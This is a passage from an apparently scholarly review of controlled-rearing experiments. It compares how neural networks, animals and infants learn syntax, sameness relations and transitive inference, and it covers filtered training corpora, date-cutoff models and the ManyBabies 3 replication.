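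| Removed from training | Test pair | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects with a prepositional phrase | A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear | −23.2 | −7.9 |
| "Only" followed by words like "ever" | Only / Even Bill would ever complain | −6.9 | −29.3 |
| Certain nouns as subjects | The dress / dresses crumples | −3.8 | −6.4 |

In the first example, a network could still learn from other sentences that verbs agree with their subjects and that a prepositional phrase can follow a noun. It had to combine these two facts and ignore the nearby plural "lights". The transformers mostly managed this, but the LSTMs often did not. With "only", the transformers had more trouble than the LSTMs.

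Transformers were better at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text, but they did not generalize better here. Accuracy also understates the effect of filtering. In both architectures, filtering tended to shrink the difference in probability between the good and bad sentences, but for many pairs the difference was large enough that the good sentence remained more probable.

Patil and colleagues used an automatic parser to find the constructions and designed the filters to remove too much rather than too little. The filters recognized between 92% and 100% of the relevant test sentences. If they worked equally well on Wikipedia, up to about one instance in twelve may have remained. For some constructions, the indirect evidence is also unclear. Patil and colleagues could not readily say, for example, which other sentences would teach a network to reject "No man has revealed at least five forks".

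A filter can also change the corpus in unintended ways. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) found that removing direct evidence had limited effects that varied by construction and model, and that it sometimes improved performance. The sentences that show how to form complex questions are complex, so removing them leaves simpler text, which may make the rule easier to learn.

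Leong and Linzen (2024) extend the method to the limits on English passives in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) extends it with influence functions, which estimate how much individual training examples affect a model's predictions.

### Why "two fluffy dogs" and not "fluffy two dogs"

Experiments with people suggested a test in which the network must choose a word order it has never seen. Participants learn an invented language in which each noun has only one modifier. When they later have to use two modifiers, they tend to put adjectives closest to the noun, then numerals, then words like "those". This order reflects the meaning of a phrase like "those two fluffy dogs", where "two" counts the fluffy dogs and "those" picks out the pair.

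Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, recreated this situation with 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They split every phrase they found with more than one of these modifiers into versions with one modifier each. On 150 test pairs, transformers with 52, 110 and 350 million weights favored the usual order 76%, 73% and 70% of the time.

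The preference was strongest for "those two dogs" over "two those dogs", at 94% for the two smaller networks and 80% for the largest. It was weakest for "those" with an adjective, where people typically show the strongest preference. The networks and people therefore tend towards the same word order, but perhaps for different reasons.

One proposed explanation is that learners place a modifier near the noun if the two often occur together. Pointwise mutual information measures this association:

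PMI(m, n) = log [p(m, n) / (p(m)p(n))],

where m is the modifier and n the noun. In the training text it averaged 3.24 for adjectives, 2.59 for numerals and 0.82 for words like "those". The ranking matches the usual order, but Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld found that the measure did not predict the networks' preferences.

They also looked for evidence that the filter had missed. They found no sentences like "Those two were very fast", which would have revealed one of the orders. Numerals followed their nouns 65,773 times, as in "step 5", and adjectives did so 29,725 times, but "those" and similar words never did. A network could have learned from this that "those" comes early, but that would not explain why its preference was so much weaker with adjectives. The filter targeted demonstratives, numerals and adjectives, not articles, so phrases like "the two dogs" may have remained. A network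 that treated "those" like "the" could have copied their order.

### Scrambled and "impossible" English

Researchers can also change the rules of English instead of removing part of it. Chomsky and others have claimed that language models learn languages that humans could not learn as easily as real ones, and therefore reveal nothing about human language. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this claim by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on altered versions of BabyLM, with five seeds for each version.

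Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random or in a fixed way that depended on the sentence's length. Others shuffled words only within short windows, or reversed them. Ordinary English was the easiest to predict throughout training. Random shuffling was the hardest, followed by fixed shuffling of whole sentences, and smaller windows were easier than larger ones. Reversed text was much closer to English in difficulty.

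The result for random shuffling is weak evidence about the learner. Ten different words have 10! possible orders, so shuffling them can add up to log₂(10!), or about 22 bits, of uncertainty that no learner could remove. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (Bowers, 2025) raises the related objection that several of the supposedly impossible languages were easy to learn. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls the ranking of the languages arbitrary.

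Three further versions allow a closer comparison. They replaced the endings of present-tense verbs with a marker for singular or plural. The marker came directly after the verb in the control version, four words later in the second, and four tokens later in the third. Kallini and colleagues measured how unexpected the marker was by its surprisal:

S(w) = −log₂ p(w | earlier words).

Surprisal was lowest when the marker came directly after the verb, but the networks also learned the counting rules. The researchers then replaced the internal activity for a singular subject with that for a plural one and tracked where this changed the marker. All three kinds of network carried the information along a similar route. The control networks developed this solution earlier, after about 1,500 training steps.

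These results contradict the claim that such models learn every language equally well, but they do not show that the models share the human boundary between possible and impossible languages. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) cites a reply by Hunter, who points out in its title that the study does not compare impossible languages with ones based on phrases (constituents). The control rule can also be stated by position, since it puts the marker zero words after the verb instead of four. The experiment may therefore show only that shorter distances are easier to learn.

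Kallini and colleagues suspect that the models are biased towards relations between nearby words. This could also explain the results for reversed English, which keeps related words as far apart as they are in ordinary English. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) cites two later studies in which models did not distinguish English from reversed English at all.

### A model limited to elementary school

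Whereas filters for a construction remove sentences, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, tried to remove everything that US schools teach after Grade 5, when pupils are about 11. They filtered a large collection of educational web pages down to 88 billion tokens and trained a model with 5 billion weights from scratch on what remained. They trained a control model of the same design in the same way on unfiltered pages.

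The filter first discarded pages on which more than 5% of the words are typically learned after age 12. Classifiers trained on labels from Google's Gemini model then estimated the grade level, and further rules removed algebraic notation and words typical of higher grades. The filter was deliberately strict, and on a separate set of graded passages it removed all the advanced ones but also about 65% of the elementary ones.

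On a second set, it let through 2.48% of 6,000 advanced passages, or about 150. Li and colleagues found clearly advanced concepts in only three of them. They also searched the training text for 126 technical phrases, such as "kinetic energy", and found at least one in 0.09% of passages. The corpus is so large that these passages, if they are of average length, contain about 79 million tokens, nearly as many as the Wikipedia corpus that Patil and colleagues used. However, one technical phrase does not make an entire passage advanced.

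Gemini is another possible source of leakage. It rewrote 9% of the material in the final phase of training, as well as the examples for later fine-tuning. Li and colleagues restricted this material to elementary content, but Gemini's training had no such limit.

The resulting model, LittleLearner, did about as well as the control on elementary mathematics and much worse on advanced material. It described Schrödinger's cat as "a cat with two faces". Even with 1,024 attempts at each Grade 8 problem, it solved less than half as many as the control according to the paper's main text, or about two thirds as many according to its appendix.

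Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on elementary problems with worked solutions and applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. This clearly improved its elementary mathematics but gave it only modest gains above Grade 5, where the control improved considerably. Including advanced problems in the reinforcement learning made no difference.

Examples in the prompt did not help with advanced problems either. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning.

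| Three examples in the prompt | Up to Grade 5 | Above Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 6.0% |
| Solutions in everyday sentences | 36.8% | 5.9% |
| Solutions as equations only | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| Answers without solutions | 9.2% | 0.2% |

Written explanations of the method changed neither the model's responses nor its accuracy. The model did imitate the length of the examples, so the examples had some effect.

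Li and colleagues conclude that the content of the original training data limited the model. Their experiments support this for the methods they tried, but those methods gave the model little chance to learn advanced material. During reinforcement learning, the researchers repeatedly narrowed the practice set to problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, which excluded any problem it never solved. The fine-tuning examples contained only elementary material. Li and colleagues suggest a future experiment that introduces topics such as negative numbers after the initial training, which would better show whether the model can learn them.

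School grades are also a rough measure of what is new to a network. LittleLearner was better at dividing by two-digit numbers than by one-digit numbers, although pupils learn to divide by one-digit numbers first. Li and colleagues excluded one type of Grade 6 problem because it looked just like Grade 3 subtraction. Larger versions of the model improved somewhat on Grades 6 and 7, where many problems still rely on elementary arithmetic, but not on Grade 8.

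### Models that know nothing after a certain date

A publication date gives a simpler boundary. Talkie, with 13 billion weights, learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published up to about 1930, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion weights, and its training text ends at 1913. Telling a current model to pretend that it is 1913 does not reliably suppress what it knows about later events, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), so it is no substitute for training on older text.

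Modern knowledge can still enter while researchers prepare the data. Old texts have to be scanned, and the latest text-recognition models sometimes insert present-day facts, so Talkie's developers used conventional recognition software. Teaching a model to follow instructions creates a similar risk if the example answers come from a modern language model. TypewriterLM's developers avoided this by taking the answers from historical documents (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). They also tested the cutoff with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and report that such models' knowledge broadly reflects their intended dates.

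A cutoff date limits what a model can know, but it does not limit how advanced the training material is or ensure that the model can tell earlier periods apart. *Chronologic* (2026) found Talkie only modestly good at matching the style of a particular decade. Talkie's training text covers a century and probably includes more from the later years.

These models could also provide a demanding test of whether a network can reach an idea that appeared only after its training data end, which event quizzes and style tests do not measure. Researchers could, for instance, test whether a model trained on text up to 1913 can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. But he had published important steps towards it from 1907 onwards, so researchers would first have to establish how much of the theory was already in the corpus. They would also have to keep later physics out of the prompts,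 because a hint could supply the missing step.

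## Same and different: tests from animal research applied to networks

Sameness is a much simpler concept than general relativity, and researchers testing for it can control far more tightly what the learner has already encountered. Psychologists developed the tests for animals and infants, and computer scientists have since adapted them for neural networks. The tests use three tasks, which make different demands on the learner.

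In the simplest task, the learner judges whether the two items in a pair are the same, as in AA, or different, as in AB. In a harder task, it matches one relation to another. A learner that sees AA has to choose BB over CD, although neither contains an A. *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks* calls the judgement of a pair a first-order relation and the match between relations a second-order relation, and treats second-order relations as the basis of reasoning by analogy. The third task uses sequences such as ABA and ABB, in which the learner has to remember an item and recognize it when it returns.

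### Bees, apes, pigeons and monkeys

Animal studies of sameness seem to contradict one another, partly because they use different tasks. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, point out that bees learn identity relations from a few training trials, while the only great apes to match AA with BB had extensive language experience or specialized training. The bees' task was easier because they only had to match one item to another, while the apes had to match relations between items. *Visual Discrimination Task in Guppies Using a Simultaneous Matching-to-Sample Procedure* describes honeybees that saw a blue or yellow sample and had to choose the same colour.

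Practice on the easier task can help with the harder one. Geiger and colleagues cite an experiment in which chimpanzees that had first learned to judge single pairs could match relations, while untrained chimpanzees failed. Similar practice has also helped crows.

Pigeons and baboons can extend "same" and "different" to new items, but how well they do so depends heavily on the variety of items in training. They may also need hundreds to tens of thousands of trials. Wright and Kelly (2017) observe in *Comparative approaches to same/different abstract-concept learning* that the ducklings that transferred a relation after one session of imprinting were much faster.

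Researchers often enlarge the training set in steps. In *Temporal dynamics of task switching and abstract-concept learning in pigeons*, the birds trained with three stimuli, then six, then twelve, before a test with new ones. If each trial shows a sample, a matching option and one other option, and the two options can swap positions, then n stimuli give 2n(n − 1) different displays: 12 with three stimuli, 60 with six and 264 with twelve. Memorizing displays soon becomes impractical, but a bird that learns a separate link for each stimulus needs only 12 links for the largest set.

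When transfer improves after training on more items, a general rule may have become easier to learn than a long list of cases, or the larger set may be more likely to contain something that resembles the new item. Researchers could separate these explanations by choosing test items that are equally unlike the nearest training item at every set size.

### Variety in large displays

Some tests show many pictures at once, which gives the animal another cue, the variety of the pictures. By the entropy measure used earlier for the ducklings' objects, 16 identical pictures have a variety of 0 bits and 16 different ones have 4 bits. An animal that answered "different" whenever variety exceeded 2 bits would get every such display right. But it would call a pair of different pictures "same", because they have only 1 bit of variety. Reducing the number of pictures is a good test of whether an animal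 relies on variety.

People are also sensitive to how varied a display is. *Visual homogeneity computations in the brain enable solving property-based visual tasks* reports that the uniformity of a display predicts how people respond when they judge whether two items are the same. Since people understand sameness, an animal's sensitivity to variety does not show that it lacks the concept. A more telling test is how the animal responds when variety and sameness would lead to different answers.

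### Repetition patterns in birds

Patterns such as ABA and AAB, which researchers have also used with chicks, are equally varied, so an animal can't use overall variety to tell them apart. *Assessing the uniqueness of language* (ten Cate, 2016) reviews an experiment in which researchers trained zebra finches and budgerigars to distinguish the two patterns and then changed the sounds. When familiar sounds appeared in new arrangements, the zebra finches relied on the position each sound had occupied in training. With entirely new sounds, they no longer distinguished the patterns, but the budgerigars still did so by following the patterns' structure.

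Several other claims that animals learn rules have weaker support. For example, researchers reported that rats had learned such patterns, but critics suggested that the test sequences resembled the training sequences in simpler ways.

In a related experiment, zebra finches learned to distinguish alternating sequences such as ABAB from grouped ones such as AABB. Only one bird transferred the distinction to new kinds of sound, and further tests showed that birds relied on local cues, such as whether two A sounds occurred in a row. Human infants also take shortcuts. According to ten Cate, infants who heard AAB patterns that always ended in the same sound used that sound to classify new sequences, and infants used the overall pattern only when no such cue was available.

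### Seven-month-old infants and the case against networks

The best-known experiment on repetition patterns tested infants. Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues (1999), in *Rule learning by seven-month-old infants*, played them two minutes of invented syllables in one pattern, such as "ga ti ga" (ABA) or "ga ti ti" (ABB). The infants then heard both patterns with new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Fifteen of the 16 infants attended longer to the pattern they had not heard in the first two minutes.

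Two more experiments ruled out simpler explanations. The consonants in the first experiment's ABA sequences had followed a regular pattern, so the second experiment used different syllables. Again, 15 of 16 infants preferred the new pattern. Infants could also have distinguished ABA from ABB just by noticing an immediate repetition, so the third experiment compared AAB with ABB. All 16 infants preferred the new pattern.

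Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants can extract abstract rules and that a popular class of simple neural networks could not. These networks learned which syllables tend to follow which, but they could not represent a variable, meaning a place in the pattern that any syllable can fill. The experiment became a standard argument that minds manipulate symbols in a way that such networks do not.

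### ManyBabies 3

In September 2026, a collaboration of 30 laboratories published a much larger test, *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026). They tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months and analysed the results of 650. They registered the design and main analysis in advance. Each infant heard 16 sequences in one pattern, three times each, then took up to 12 test trials with new syllables in both patterns.

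The infants showed no preference. Looking times, averaged from the published figures for the 12 trials, were 6.03 seconds for the familiar pattern and 6.07 seconds for the new one, a difference of less than 1%. In the first 1999 experiment, infants had listened to the new pattern 40% longer. The confidence interval in the 2026 analysis excludes a preference of more than about 3% in either direction.

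Visser and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 30 in favour of no effect, meaning the data were about 30 times more probable without an effect than with one. This figure depends on which effect sizes are assumed to be plausible if there is an effect. The researchers used a flat prior, under which huge effects are as likely as small ones, and this tends to favour the null hypothesis. The narrow confidence interval is more convincing because it does not depend on the prior.

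Age, exposure to several languages and the method of measuring attention made no detectable difference. Because of a technical error, 31 infants at one laboratory heard the sequences for longer, four minutes, and were left out of the main analysis. The longer exposure did not help them.

Unlike the original syllables, the new ones were natural speech with matched pitch and length, and used sounds common to many languages. This difference is unlikely to fully explain the lack of an effect, because an earlier study of 96 Dutch infants used the original recordings and also found no effect. FORRT's *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants*, an entry in a database of replications, lists that earlier study as a failed replication. A previous meta-analysis of 91 studies found a small average effect of 0.25 standard deviations, but this average could have been inflated if studies with positive results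 were more likely to be published.

### What the null result changes

The 1999 argument had two premises, that infants extend the pattern to new syllables and that simple networks cannot. ManyBabies 3 removes much of the support for the first premise but does not affect the second, which depends on mathematics and on experiments with networks.

The result does not favor networks either. Several researchers had responded to Marcus and colleagues by building networks that reproduced the infants' success, but infants of this age may not have that ability, or at least may not show it in such tests.

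Looking times share a weakness with the imprinting tests on chicks, since an infant could tell two patterns apart and find them equally interesting. Two follow-up projects are using pupil size and brain activity to look for signs of learning that looking times might miss. Visser and colleagues conclude that infants' rule learning at the very least depends on context. Even this cautious conclusion weakens the original claim, because a general ability to follow ABA with any syllables should not depend on small details of the sounds.

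### Networks with distributed inputs

Geiger and colleagues attribute the older networks' failure to how those networks represented items. Each item or property had its own input unit, which gave the networks no basis for judging new ones, as in the opening section's example with letters. Geiger and colleagues instead represented each item as a list of random numbers. A new item then activates the same units as the old ones, so the trained weights apply to it.

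Suitable weights exist even in a simple network. For two items a and b, it can compute

Σᵢ [max(0, aᵢ − bᵢ) + max(0, bᵢ − aᵢ)] = Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers in position i. The sum is zero only if the items are identical. For instance, the items (0.2, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.1) give 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, so they are different. The experiments asked whether training would find a solution of this kind.

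None of the training items appeared in the tests. The table shows roughly how much training the networks needed, under the best settings the researchers found, to perform well on new items.

| Task | Training needed |
|---|---|
| Judge one pair | More than 1,000 examples |
| Continue an ABA sequence | Tens of thousands of presentations |
| Match relations, no earlier practice | More than 20,000 examples |
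| Match relations, reusing a network trained on pairs | Up to 2,000 further examples |

On single pairs, accuracy rose above chance almost immediately and became nearly perfect. The network never saw the same training pair twice, so memorizing pairs could not have helped. It may still rely on similarity, but between the two items in a pair rather than between the whole display and an earlier one. That still counts as an abstraction, though it may be a coarse one. Two random lists of numbers are usually far apart, so the test did not show whether the network could tell nearly identical items from identical ones.

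Like the infants, the ABA network received only correct sequences. It trained on all 380 ABA sequences that can be made from 20 items, and passed a test if, given a new item A, it produced a different item and then A again. It mastered the training sequences long before it could do this with new items. It also needed hundreds of times more presentations than the 48 sequences each infant heard in ManyBabies 3, so it is a poor model of how infants would learn the pattern in two minutes.

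For the relation-matching task, Geiger and colleagues also reused a network that could already judge single pairs, applying it to each pair and then to the two results. The combined network scored above chance without training on the new task, which resembles the result for chimpanzees that had first learned to judge pairs. But the researchers had connected the three comparisons by hand, so the network did not have to learn that the task consisted of them.

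Matching one "different" pair with another remained the hardest case, which the formula above may explain. Every identical pair produces zeros, but AB and CD usually produce different numbers, so the network still has to learn that both sets of numbers mean "different".

A network can give the correct final answer without having worked out "same" or "different" for each pair. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set out a stricter criterion. Suppose the network receives AA and CD, and researchers replace its internal values for AA with those from a pair of two different letters, such as EF, without changing the input. If the network has been comparing relations, its answer should switch from "no match" to "match". Changing a disc on Othello-GPT's internal board provides the same kind of evidence.

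### Networks that learn from images

Images make the task harder, because a network has to find the two objects before it can compare them. Kim, Ricci and Serre reported in 2018 that convolutional networks had difficulty learning the relation. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* confirmed this with squiggles, which are outlines of irregular closed shapes. Both a convolutional network and a vision transformer, trained from scratch on 6,400 images made from 1,200 squiggles, performed at chance on images made from 100 new ones.

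Networks with earlier training did much better. The most successful had been trained with CLIP, which teaches a network to match images with their captions. The researchers then trained each network further on one of four types of object and tested it on all four. The table gives the median accuracy of the CLIP vision transformer over five random seeds. Guessing would give 50%.

| Further training on | Squiggles | Handwritten characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
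|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

The network trained on squiggles succeeded with photographs, which look nothing like squiggles, so similarity to its training images cannot explain the result. However, one of the five seeds did substantially worse. The networks trained on coloured shapes or photographs may have learned to compare colours and textures instead of outlines. A network that compared only colour would still be responding to a relation, though not the one the researchers intended. It would label every pair of black squiggles "same" and score 50%.

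In all these images, "same" meant identical pixel by pixel, apart from position, so the networks could have solved the task by comparing small visual details. But CLIP networks also reached up to 90% accuracy on realistic images of three-dimensional objects without further training on such images, which makes a purely pixel-based comparison less likely.

### Does earlier training break the rearing logic?

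The CLIP networks had been trained on a huge collection of images and captions before the experiment. Even without further training, a linear classifier could use their features to distinguish "same" from "different" with 80% to 100% accuracy, depending on the type of object. Much of what the test required was therefore already present. The captions may have included phrases such as "two identical chairs". The near-perfect scores show that an ordinary transformer can represent the relation, but they don't show what experience it needs to learn it.

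Comparisons between the rows of the table are better controlled. All four networks had the same earlier training, so the difference in results between training on squiggles and training on photographs must come from the later stage. Researchers can thus use controlled rearing to study the part of a learner's experience that they vary, even if the rest is unknown.

Earlier training is less of a problem when researchers know what it contained. In some experiments, Geiger and colleagues first trained their random item codes on up to ten yes-or-no properties, comparable to "blue" or "four-sided". The properties were random and involved one item at a time, so they did not teach sameness, but this training still made sameness faster to learn. A similar experiment with images could first train a network on scenes that never contain two matching objects, and then on squiggles. If the network then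 succeeded with photographs, that would show that general visual experience is enough preparation, without examples of sameness.

### Practice on many small tasks

Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, kept the training data the same and changed how the networks learned from them. They used the kinds of convolutional network that Kim, Ricci and Serre had tested, with two, four or six convolutional layers and random starting weights. The images showed ten types of shape, including arrows, polygons and scrambled figures. Each type had 1,000 tasks, and each task had 4 to 10 labelled practice images and three test images. If the task sizes were equally common, there were about 100,000 images.

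With ordinary training, the networks performed at about chance on average, even on new images of familiar types. The exceptions were mainly a two-layer network that reached 99% on scrambled figures and 80% on lines. Gupta and colleagues then applied meta-learning, which searches for starting weights that adapt well to each small task. For task t, the adapted weights are

φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ),

where θ is the shared set of starting weights, Lₜ measures the error on the task, ∇Lₜ(θ) gives the direction in which that error rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. Ordinary training lowers the total error of one set of weights. Meta-learning adjusts θ to lower the total error after adaptation.

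The six-layer network became almost perfect on all ten types of shape. Gupta and colleagues then trained it on nine types at a time and tested it on the tenth. It scored about 95% or more on seven of the ten withheld types, and did worse on arrows, lines and scrambled figures. Lines were the hardest, but it still scored above chance on them. Much larger networks pretrained on photographs had failed on lines in a previous study.

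All the training was on known images, so this is a true rearing experiment. It rules out the explanation that convolutional networks lack the structure needed for the relation. But during testing, the meta-learning networks also got a few labelled examples with each small task, which could have helped them adjust to the new shapes. A fairer comparison would give the ordinarily trained network the same examples and let it adapt too.

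The result has a parallel in older work with monkeys. *Transfer of the Nonmatch-to-Goal rule in Monkeys across Cognitive Domains* describes experiments by the psychologist Harry Harlow, in which monkeys repeatedly had to learn which of two objects to choose. After practice with many pairs, they did better from the start with new ones. Harlow called this "learning to learn". In both cases, the problems have different items but a common structure, so the learner benefits from learning the structure.

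### A theory of fresh symbols

When a test uses letters or other symbols, the network doesn't have to find objects in an image. The opening section described a theory by Boix-Adserà and colleagues that explains how a transformer can label strings of symbols it has not seen. Guan and Bradic's *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter* (May 2026) extends that theory to classification with logistic loss, a standard measure of error for choosing between labels.

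Guan and Bradic compare the trained network with an ideal classifier that receives only the template, αα or αβ, not the letters. The two differ because training strings happen to share letters that are irrelevant to their labels, as AB and AC share A. Guan and Bradic call these overlaps collisions and represent them as a graph in which each training string is a point and a line joins any two strings that share a letter.

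With the 15 training letters of the opening example, two random "same" strings share a letter 6.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for a "same" string and a "different" one, and 25.7% for two "different" strings. The diversity measure ρ, which is 7.5 here, does not capture these differences. Guan and Bradic show that models trained on two sets with the same ρ and the same number of collisions can generalize differently, depending on which strings collide.

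Their main theorem gives a condition for success. If the ideal classifier's margin (how far its score lies on the correct side of zero) is larger than the disturbance from collisions, the network labels a string of new symbols correctly with a probability of at least

1 − r exp(−np/8) − δ,

where r is the number of templates, n the number of training strings, p the frequency of the rarest template, and δ the accepted risk that the bound on collisions fails. Suppose researchers draw 225 training strings at random. If one in 15 is "same", the middle term is 0.31, which makes the guarantee weak. If half are "same", it falls below 0.000002. Balancing the labels therefore strengthens the guarantee without adding any data, provided that the collisions remain harmless.

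The theory also complicates the contrast between associations and rules. In the network it describes, only the final layer learns, and its score for a new string x is

f(x) = (1/λn) Σᵢ cᵢYᵢK(Xᵢ, x),

where Xᵢ is a training string, Yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1), cᵢ is a learned weight, K measures similarity, and λ controls the penalty on large weights. The network classifies PP by adding up its similarities to the training strings, much as an associative account would propose. But K does not change if the same renaming of letters is applied to both strings, and it can treat PP as more similar to AA than to AB even though PP shares no letter with either.

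A learner of this kind uses association to respond to sameness in symbols it has never seen. The abstraction lies in the similarity measure, which the transformer's architecture supplies before training begins. In an ordinary transformer, all the layers learn, so training can change the similarity measure too. Explaining such a model's success therefore requires finding out how much of that measure existed before training.

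## Transitive inference in animals, small transformers and large models

Sameness is a relation between two items, but an order such as tallest to shortest can link any number of them. Someone who knows that Alice is taller than Betty, and that Betty is taller than Carol, can conclude that Alice is taller than Carol without seeing the two together. Psychologists call this transitive inference. Jean Piaget, who studied how children's thinking develops, believed that it emerged at about age seven, but Colombo and Scarf describe an experiment in which four-year-olds succeeded after repeated training on the individual comparisons. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) lists monkeys, rats, wasps and fish among the animals studied with such tasks.

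Transitive inference looks like logical deduction, and much of the research on animals and neural networks asks whether it is.

### Why the critical pair is B and D

In the standard task, the experimenter arranges arbitrary items, such as photographs, in an order that the animal never sees as a whole. On each trial, the animal sees two items and earns a reward for choosing the higher-ranked one. *Discovering Implied Serial Order Through Model-Free and Model-Based Learning* describes a list of seven items, A to G. The animal trains only on the six neighbouring pairs, from AB to FG, and then takes a test with all 21 pairs.

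Many of the 15 new pairs are weak tests of whether an animal has learned an order, because they include A or G. Choosing A is always rewarded and choosing G never is, so an animal can choose A over D, or D over G, without any notion of order. Pairs of items from the middle are more informative, because each of those items is the right choice beside one neighbour and the wrong choice beside the other. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* gives this as one reason researchers moved from three items to five. With three items, the only new pair consists of the two ends, whereas five items provide a new pair, B and D, that includes neither end.

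Accuracy usually rises with the distance between two items in the order (the symbolic distance effect). It also tends to be higher for pairs that include an end item (the end-item effect), and some studies find an advantage for trained pairs (the memorization effect). In *Transfer of a Serial Representation between Two Distinct Tasks by Rhesus Macaques*, monkeys learning nine-item lists were nearly perfect on distant pairs such as A and G after one session, but still made many errors on neighbouring pairs.

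The distance effect is evidence against step-by-step deduction. An animal that reasoned from B to C, then from C to D and so on, would need more steps for distant pairs and should find them harder. If it instead placed the items along something like a mental line, it should find distant pairs easier to tell apart.

End items can produce a distance effect by themselves, however, because distant pairs are more likely to include one. A learner that has learned only that A always wins and G always loses, and guesses on every other pair, would score 70% at distance 2, 75% at distance 3, 83% at distance 4 and 100% beyond that. A distance effect is therefore evidence of an ordered list only if it remains when pairs containing an end item are excluded.

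### Explanations based on reward

In associative accounts, an animal learns a value for each item and chooses the item with the higher value. This easily explains choices involving the end items, but the choice between B and D is harder to explain. Each is the correct option in half of the pairs in which it appears, and if the animal makes no mistakes, each earns a reward every time the animal chooses it.

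One proposal, called value transfer, is that an item gains some value from the better item it is paired with. Suppose the gain is 0.2 times the fraction of trials in which the better item is correct. B gains 0.2 from A, which is always correct, while D gains 0.1 from C, which is correct half the time. The animal then prefers B to D without having compared them or represented the order.

Another explanation is based on the animal's history of rewarded and unrewarded choices. Animals may quickly learn to choose A over B, because choosing A is always rewarded, so they would seldom choose B without reward. If they took longer to learn to choose C over D, they would choose D without reward more often, and B would end up with a better reward record than D.

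Several experiments with macaques made an item's reward history conflict with its place in the list. *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* (Jensen, Alkan and colleagues, 2017) began with a block of trials that showed only F and G. Choosing F earned a reward every time, so an associative learner should have given it a high value and then struggled with the full list, where F is second from the bottom. The early training did not disrupt the monkeys' learning of the list. Over many sessions, they came to expect that new items would rank above F. People, who were new to the task, at first favoured F over new items but quickly stopped.

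*Reward associations do not explain transitive inference* varied the size of each item's reward so that pursuing the largest expected reward always conflicted with following the order. Algorithms that learn only from reward cannot reach high accuracy under this schedule, but the monkeys learned to follow the order. Reward alone therefore did not determine their choices, though it may still have influenced them.

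*Inferential Learning of Serial Order of Perceptual Categories by Rhesus Monkeys* (Tanner, Jensen and colleagues, 2017) used five categories instead of five fixed pictures and kept introducing new examples of each category during training. The monkeys still learned the order, so they had not simply attached a value to each picture.

The evidence from birds is more mixed. *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task* reports that adult chickens can make transitive inferences, and that an associative model alone cannot explain the choices of some birds. *Individual differences could explain the failure in transitive inference formation in pigeons* reports that pigeons failed to make transitive inferences when rewards were probabilistic.

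These controls make it unlikely that reward history alone explains the monkeys' success. They suggest that the monkeys represented the order in some form, but not that they reasoned logically, because even a very simple learner can acquire an order from neighbouring pairs.

### How additive scores produce transitivity

Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, proved that a broad range of basic learning models succeed at the task and show the familiar behavioural patterns. Cheng and Lippl restate the theory in terms of an output with two parts:

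f(j, k) = rⱼ − rₖ + tⱼₖ,

where rⱼ and rₖ are scores for the two items and tⱼₖ is a term for that particular pair. The model chooses item j if f is positive and item k if it is negative. For an untrained pair, t is zero, so the choice depends only on the scores. If B has a higher score than C, and C has a higher score than D, then B must have a higher score than D. Transitivity follows from subtracting numbers, and the model performs no logical step.

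Training gives the items useful scores because many standard learning methods tend toward small weights, which is known as norm minimization. A model could also fit the six trained pairs by setting all the scores to zero and storing the pairs in t, like a lookup table, but it would then have no basis for choosing between B and D.

An illustrative calculation, not taken from the paper, shows the effect. A model has one weight for each of seven items and one for each of the six trained pairs. All the features are equally strong, and the output must be exactly 1 for every trained pair. Storing only the pairs takes six weights of 1, so the squared weights sum to 6. Using only item scores takes weights of 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −3, which gives a sum of 28. The solution with the smallest sum, 4.77, combines the two. Its item scores are as follows.

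| A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.23 | −0.62 |

For the trained pair BC, the scores contribute 0.23 − 0.08 = 0.15 and the pair feature supplies the other 0.85. The untrained pair BD gets nothing from a pair feature, so its margin of 0.23 in favour of B comes from the scores alone. The margin for B over F is 0.46, so the distance effect appears even without end items. The end-item effect also appears, since the margin for A over C is 0.54, larger than the margin for B over D, although both pairs are two positions apart.

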